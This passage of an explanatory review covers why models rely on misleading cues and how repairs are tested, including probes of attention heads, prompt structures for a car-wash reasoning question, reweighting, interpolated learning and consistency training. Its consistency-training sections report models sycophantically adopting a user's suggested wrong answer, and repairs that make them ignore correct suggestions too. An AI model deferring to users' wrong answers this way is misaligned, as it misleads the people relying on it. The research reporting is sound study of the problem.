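Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, separates the two in networks of about 40,000 parameters, which are not language models. Each network saw a series of boards with numbers in five slots and had to predict the category of the next board. Only the total in slot 1 mattered. A high total turned a hidden switch on, a low one turned it off, and a middle one left it unchanged. The switch determined the probabilities for the next board.

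Before training, a probe correctly read the total in slot 1 on 26% to 37% of boards. After training, it did so on 97% to 98%, while its accuracy on the other four slots fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. Training had organised the network around what the task required. The network's average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed histories its predicted probabilities were off by a total variation distance of about 0.25. That is the distance between the probabilities for "on" and "off", so the error was as large as if the network had the switch's state wrong. In a related set of networks, nearly all the misread boards had totals close to the cutoffs between categories.

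Tsiokos then trained networks to report the totals as well as predict the next board. These reports were often right, but the part of the network that made the prediction didn't receive them. Connecting the reports to that part reduced the number of misread boards in three training runs from 331 to 117, from 725 to 43, and from 637 to 39.

The networks could also lose the ability to calculate the totals. Tsiokos took three networks that calculated them perfectly on 1,555 test sequences and trained them further on prediction alone. After a single update with a standard training method, the networks were right on only 393, 5 and 518 sequences. When he stopped the prediction error from changing the part of the network that calculated the totals, the calculation stayed perfect.

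The network uses the right feature, the total in slot 1, but its version of that total is slightly inaccurate where accuracy matters most. No spurious cue is involved, so the experiment supports another explanation for uneven performance alongside shortcut learning. Tsiokos doesn't claim that the same happens in larger systems, and describes it as something to test.

**Irrelevant details in physics problems.** Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, looked inside actual language models. They wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, and used algebra software to prove that the differences couldn't affect the answer. In one problem, the user asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor was 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability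 it gave that answer fell by almost two-thirds (a drop of 1.03 in its natural logarithm).

The researchers called a problem sensitive if the logarithm fell by at least 0.5 in any of the three altered versions. Of the 140 problems, 70 were sensitive for Qwen and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. 25 were sensitive for both, compared with 16 expected by chance, so sensitivity depends partly on the problem and partly on the model.

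These rates are hard to interpret because the measure takes the largest of three drops, which will usually be above zero even if the edits move the probability at random. The measure also concerns confidence, so a problem can count as sensitive even when every answer is right. The largest drops are more informative. When the answer was 6.928 newton-metres and the problem also mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9, the log probability fell by 10.03, which is a more than 20,000-fold drop in probability. Qwen probably favoured the number in the prompt. But across all the problems with this kind of distracting quantity, the size of the drop was almost uncorrelated (0.07) with how close that quantity was to the right answer.

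Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe to predict whether a problem was sensitive from Qwen's activations before it answered. Given one sensitive problem and one stable one, the probe ranked them correctly 76% of the time. A predictor based on Qwen's uncertainty about its next token scored 73%, and with 135 problems the difference could easily be due to chance. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly did as well (77%). The activations are useful for flagging risky problems, but this result doesn't show that they contain a signal specific to cue use. Sensitive problems also tend to be difficult, although the probe kept most of its accuracy after a correction for difficulty.

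To test for causes, the researchers switched off four attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) on 20 problems where the effect was strong. The sensitivity disappeared, and one head accounted for nearly all of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and switching off the heads hardly changed accuracy on 40 other problems, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

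However, removing the heads reversed the effect on average. On a scale where 1 means that the drop is gone, the average was 1.87. At that average, a distracting number that originally lowered the logarithm by 2 would now raise it by about 1.7, so the model would be more confident with the number than without it. Mishra and colleagues also report an average of 0.97 after capping each problem at 1, but the cap hides this reversal. The heads clearly contribute to the distractor's effect, but removing them doesn't make Qwen's confidence independent of the distractor.

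The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a larger reasoning model from DeepSeek at the places the researchers tried. Other components may have the same effect in those models, or the method may be unsuitable, since it becomes unstable when the original drop is small. The heads in Qwen are part of how an irrelevant number changes its confidence, but Mishra and colleagues did not vary Qwen's training, so their experiment does not show how it learned to respond to that number.

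## Reducing reliance on cues and checking that it worked

A developer can try to reduce a model's reliance on a cue without knowing where the model learned it. The easiest way is to change the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. The developer can also change the training data or train the model to answer the same way with and without the cue. Any of these can replace one fixed habit with another instead of fixing the problem. For example, a model that used to recommend walking for every short trip might now recommend driving for every trip to a car wash, even when the user only wants to buy a gift card.

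### Changing the prompt

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car wash question correctly in 17 of 20 tries when Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, a structure used in job interview coaching. Supplying facts without this structure helped less. When Jo told the model that the user was at home with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, it was right in 6 of 20 tries. The structure and the facts together gave 19 of 20, and adding some further background gave 20 of 20. Jo credits the added facts with 10 percentage points and the background with 5, but the differences between 17, 19 and 20 could easily be due to chance.

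The model described the task as being about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and as being about the person in the three wrong ones. Writing down the goal may therefore have brought out the requirement that the car be at the car wash, although a model already inclined to recommend driving might also describe the task that way. The structure raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.9 seconds.

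In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its perfect score with the short prompt across 100 tries. Inside the interview-coaching product's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long, it was right 0 or 6 times out of 20, depending on which job candidate's profile the prompt contained. The proposed explanation is that other instructions, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the reasoning structure, and then recommended driving.

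Answering too early is a plausible explanation, because a model can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet, but it doesn't fit most of the failures. In the version that scored 0, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there, and in the other version only seven did. If answering too early were the only problem, many of these answers should have mentioned the requirement later on. The product's prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which may have left little room for reasoning. The study did not test removing these instructions one at a time. It also did not test Sonnet 4.6 on the question alone, so it can't show how much of the 100% was due to the structure.

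Neither study included a trip for which walking was the right answer, so a prompt that merely made the model favour driving would have scored just as well.

Li and colleagues tested for this with the minimal pairs of CORE-100. They preregistered the test, fixing their analysis before collecting the data. They tested four models with each of three instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. This made 12 comparisons with the models' ordinary answers. They corrected for the number of tests because 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive.

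Only one comparison passed. In it, breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Selectivity is the gap between how often the model chose the demanding action with the requirement and without it. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

Telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions made it slightly less selective (−0.044). The model acted on real requirements about as often as before, but on absent ones 5 percentage points more often. On the older HOB benchmark, the same instruction had seemed to help, as the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%.

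Caution alone doesn't explain that gain, because GPT-5.4 improved both on HOB prompts with the requirement (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and on those without it (from 58.9% to 70.9%). The benchmarks also differ in format. HOB lets models answer freely, whereas CORE-100 asks for the choice on the first line, which may stop a model from listing the conditions first. The results show that the instruction's benefit doesn't carry over reliably from one test to another, but they are weaker evidence that it never helps.

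An overall score can hide a drop on the prompts an instruction was meant to help with. With the same instruction, Llama 4 Scout's overall HOB score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on the target prompts, those with a hidden requirement, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The whole gain came from prompts without a hidden requirement.

The most harmful instruction was to imagine that the main resource or place in the question was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 act on absent requirements 31 points more often and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy when the requirement was present hardly changed, so a test with only those questions would not have revealed the problem.

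### Changing the training data

Developers who can retrain a model can make the cue less useful during training. One way is to add counterfactual examples, which are copies of existing items edited so that the right answer changes but the cue stays the same. For example, if training includes both versions of the earlier sentence about the judge and the actor, word overlap no longer predicts the label.

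Training a model on edited examples requires someone to identify the cue, write the edits and check the new answers. The edits can also introduce another cue, as happened when the passive sentences added to BERT's training all had the same label.

Reweighting uses the existing data but makes some items count more. Suppose a cue points to the right answer on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no training items and to the wrong one on the other 100. With equal weights, a rule that follows the cue is right on 90% of the items. If each of the 100 exceptions counts nine times, both groups have a total weight of 900, so that rule is right on only 50% of the total weight, while the intended rule is still right on every item.

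The drawback is that 100 items now supply half of the training signal. A standard formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted items divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 1,800²/9,000 = 360, so the data are about as informative as 360 equally weighted items.

Label errors also matter more with reweighting. Suppose 2% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 18 of the 900 matching items will look like exceptions, and 2 of the 100 real exceptions will look like matches. Of the 116 apparent exceptions, 18 (about 16%) are mislabelled, and reweighting increases their influence on the model.

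A developer who doesn't know the cue can train a small, weak model first and treat the items it gets wrong as exceptions to the cue. This saves work, but it also picks up items that are difficult or mislabelled. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller say in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) that reweighting training items mainly changes a model's final classification layer and can leave the cue in its internal representations.

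Their method, Interpolated Learning, changes those representations during training. It pairs each item the weak model got right with a random item that has the same label but that the weak model got wrong, and mixes the two:

*z* = (1 − *λ*) *z*(common) + *λ* *z*(exception)

Here *z* stands for the numbers the network uses to represent an item, and *λ* is a random value between 0 and 0.5. Suppose one of these numbers is 1 when a cue is present and −1 when an opposing cue is present. At *λ* = 0.25, mixing the two items gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the cue is half as strong. The label is still correct because both items share it.

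The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on three datasets and tested it on sets where the usual cues are less reliable. Their method raised average accuracy on these sets to 67.1%, from 50.7% with ordinary training. The best of nine other methods reached 63.2%. Accuracy on ordinary test items was almost unchanged (87.8% and 87.4%). This is good evidence that BERT had not learned to do the opposite of what the cues suggest, because that would have lowered its accuracy on ordinary items.

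The method left much of the problem unfixed. On one dataset, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy on the shifted test rose from 33.8% to only 56.9%. The method also helped larger models, including one with 3 billion parameters, but even these are small by today's standards. The models were also trained for specific classification tasks rather than general conversation.

### Training on many cues at once

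A developer can't list every cue, so a useful repair would also work on new ones. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with models that answer questions about images. They started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o and human reviewers then selected errors that a misleading cue might explain, such as an umbrella suggesting rain on a sunny day.

For each candidate cue, the researchers generated ten images with it and ten without. They kept 124 cues for which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower when the cue was present. They then fine-tuned two open models on some of the cues and tested them on others. The table gives accuracy on real questions containing cues that were not used in training, and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

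| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, new cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Real questions with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

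Fine-tuning on synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on new cues. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions raised it much less, so extra practice with the format can't explain the gain. The held-out fifth contains only about 25 real questions, but the effect is large, and accuracy on held-out synthetic images rose by similar amounts.

The fine-tuned models scored 14 to 17 points lower on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that models normally rely on shortcuts to do well on these questions, so discouraging shortcuts lowers their scores. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. The tempting answer was wrong in every training example with a misleading cue, so a model could improve by avoiding whatever answer the picture first suggests. That rule would help with new misleading cues but hurt performance on ordinary questions, which matches the results.

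Images in which the cue points to the right answer, such as an umbrella in the rain, would help distinguish these explanations. The synthetic images don't include any, because the right answer is the same whether or not the cue is present. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but some of the gain was lost.

A warning in the prompt had a smaller effect but did less harm. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the real questions with misleading cues rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 80.5% to 78.6%.

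### Training for consistency

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In the simpler one, the model first answers a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. The developer then adds a remark such as "I like answer A" to the prompt and trains the model to give the same response. The other version trains the model so that its activations on the new prompt match those on the plain prompt, over the text that both prompts end with.

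Neither version needs a list of right answers, because both train the model to match its own behaviour on the plain question. But if the model gets that question wrong, training teaches it to repeat the mistake.

The researchers first checked that activations were a sensible target. When they copied the activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Training the activations to match achieved part of this improvement (64%). Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, and the simpler one did so without lowering accuracy on plain questions. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo was generally less effective than training on the model's own answers.

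In these tests, the user always suggested a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get full marks. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training might teach models to ignore too much.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether this happens. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four kinds of consistency training, including both of the earlier versions. They then took questions that the models got wrong unaided and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one.

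Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion, correct or incorrect, on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less often. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for incorrect ones, depending on the method and model.

Some of this is to be expected. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions in training (about 20%) were right, while a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so ignoring the suggestions was a good rule for the training data. A model that can't answer a question also has little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one. But real users may know more than the model. If a model gets 30% of some hard questions right unaided, and its users' suggestions are right 60% of the time, it will be 30 points less accurate if it ignores the suggestions than if it follows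 them.

Using the right answers in training did not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues tried correcting the target when the suggestion was right and dropping other examples with wrong targets. On Gemma, this preserved more of the influence of right suggestions but removed less of the influence of wrong ones. They cite a more promising 2026 experiment in which Qian Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with suggestions that were right half the time. Those models still did well when the suggestion was right.

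How well the repairs worked also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, the two methods that train activations or attention patterns reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. Varying the suggestion's position during training improved results when it came at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the beginning.

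The researchers also examined a few attention heads that carry the suggestion's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they have when the prompt contains no suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. After training, the models still had this mechanism but seemed to use it less strongly.

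These small models answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering could behave differently. However, Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tang and Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models also became less likely to agree with a correct user after similar training.

### Checking a repair

The basic check is to score both members of each pair and report the two results separately. Even then, a model can appear to resist a cue because it favors a particular answer. After one kind of consistency training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that had no suggestion. A model with this bias will often appear to resist a suggestion of A, B or C simply because it favors D. Testers should therefore also check the distribution of the model's answers when there is no cue.

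Tests should include cues that were left out of training, as well as new questions. If a model does well on new questions with the old cue, that shows only that it hasn't memorised the training items. The simpler kind of consistency training reduced Llama's reliance on the suggestion used in training, but its average reliance on five other kinds of cue, including a planted earlier answer and misleading worked examples, fell by only 0.05 percentage points.

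It is also useful to measure the effect of fine-tuning itself. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own answers without showing them any suggestions. On Gemma, this alone produced two-thirds of the simpler method's reduction in how often the model followed wrong suggestions of the kind used in training, but on Llama it made the problem worse. Later fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models more likely to follow suggestions, whether or not they had been repaired, so developers should repeat the test after each round of training.

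Repeated samples show whether a change is larger than the model's ordinary variation. Jo's 17 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. More samples of the same question narrow that range but can't show whether the repair works on other questions. Li and colleagues used 100 pairs and sampled each version seven times. Their 95% intervals for a change in selectivity still mostly extended 0.03 to 0.07 either side of the estimate, so even that design could miss small improvements.

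**Testing the grader.** Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive". If an answer discussed both, the program marked it as ambiguous, so every prompt scored 0%. The replacement searched for recommendations such as "should drive", but Jo first had to remove the asterisks that mark bold text because they interfered with the matching.

An AI grader can mark correct answers wrong if it is given a description of a hidden requirement that the scenario doesn't contain. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew from the labelled choices. Given only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it graded all 480 correctly. They then also gave it a description of the hidden requirement, using the same description for the versions of a scenario with and without that requirement. It still graded every answer correctly when the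 requirement was present, but when the requirement was absent, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong.

With that grader, accuracy on the 120 answers without the requirement would appear to be under 1% when it was 80%. A developer might then try to fix the model when the fault was in the grader. The safest way to test a grader is to have it score known right and wrong answers to both versions of each question.

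Suppose a developer tests two repairs on 100 pairs of questions about trips, collecting ten answers to each question. In one question of each pair, the user needs the car at the destination, and in the other they can walk. The developer also runs an ordinary benchmark in which the user needs the car in 80% of the questions. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Before | Cautious prompt | Repair that works |
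|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends driving when the car is needed | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Recommends driving when it isn't | 20% | 38% | 20% |
| Accuracy on the ordinary benchmark | 72% | 83% | 86% |
| Selectivity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% | 84% |

The two repairs raise the benchmark score by similar amounts, 11 and 14 points. But for every 100 answers to each version, the cautious prompt corrects 18 errors on trips that need the car and adds 18 on trips that don't. It raises the score only because the benchmark has four times as many questions about trips that need the car.
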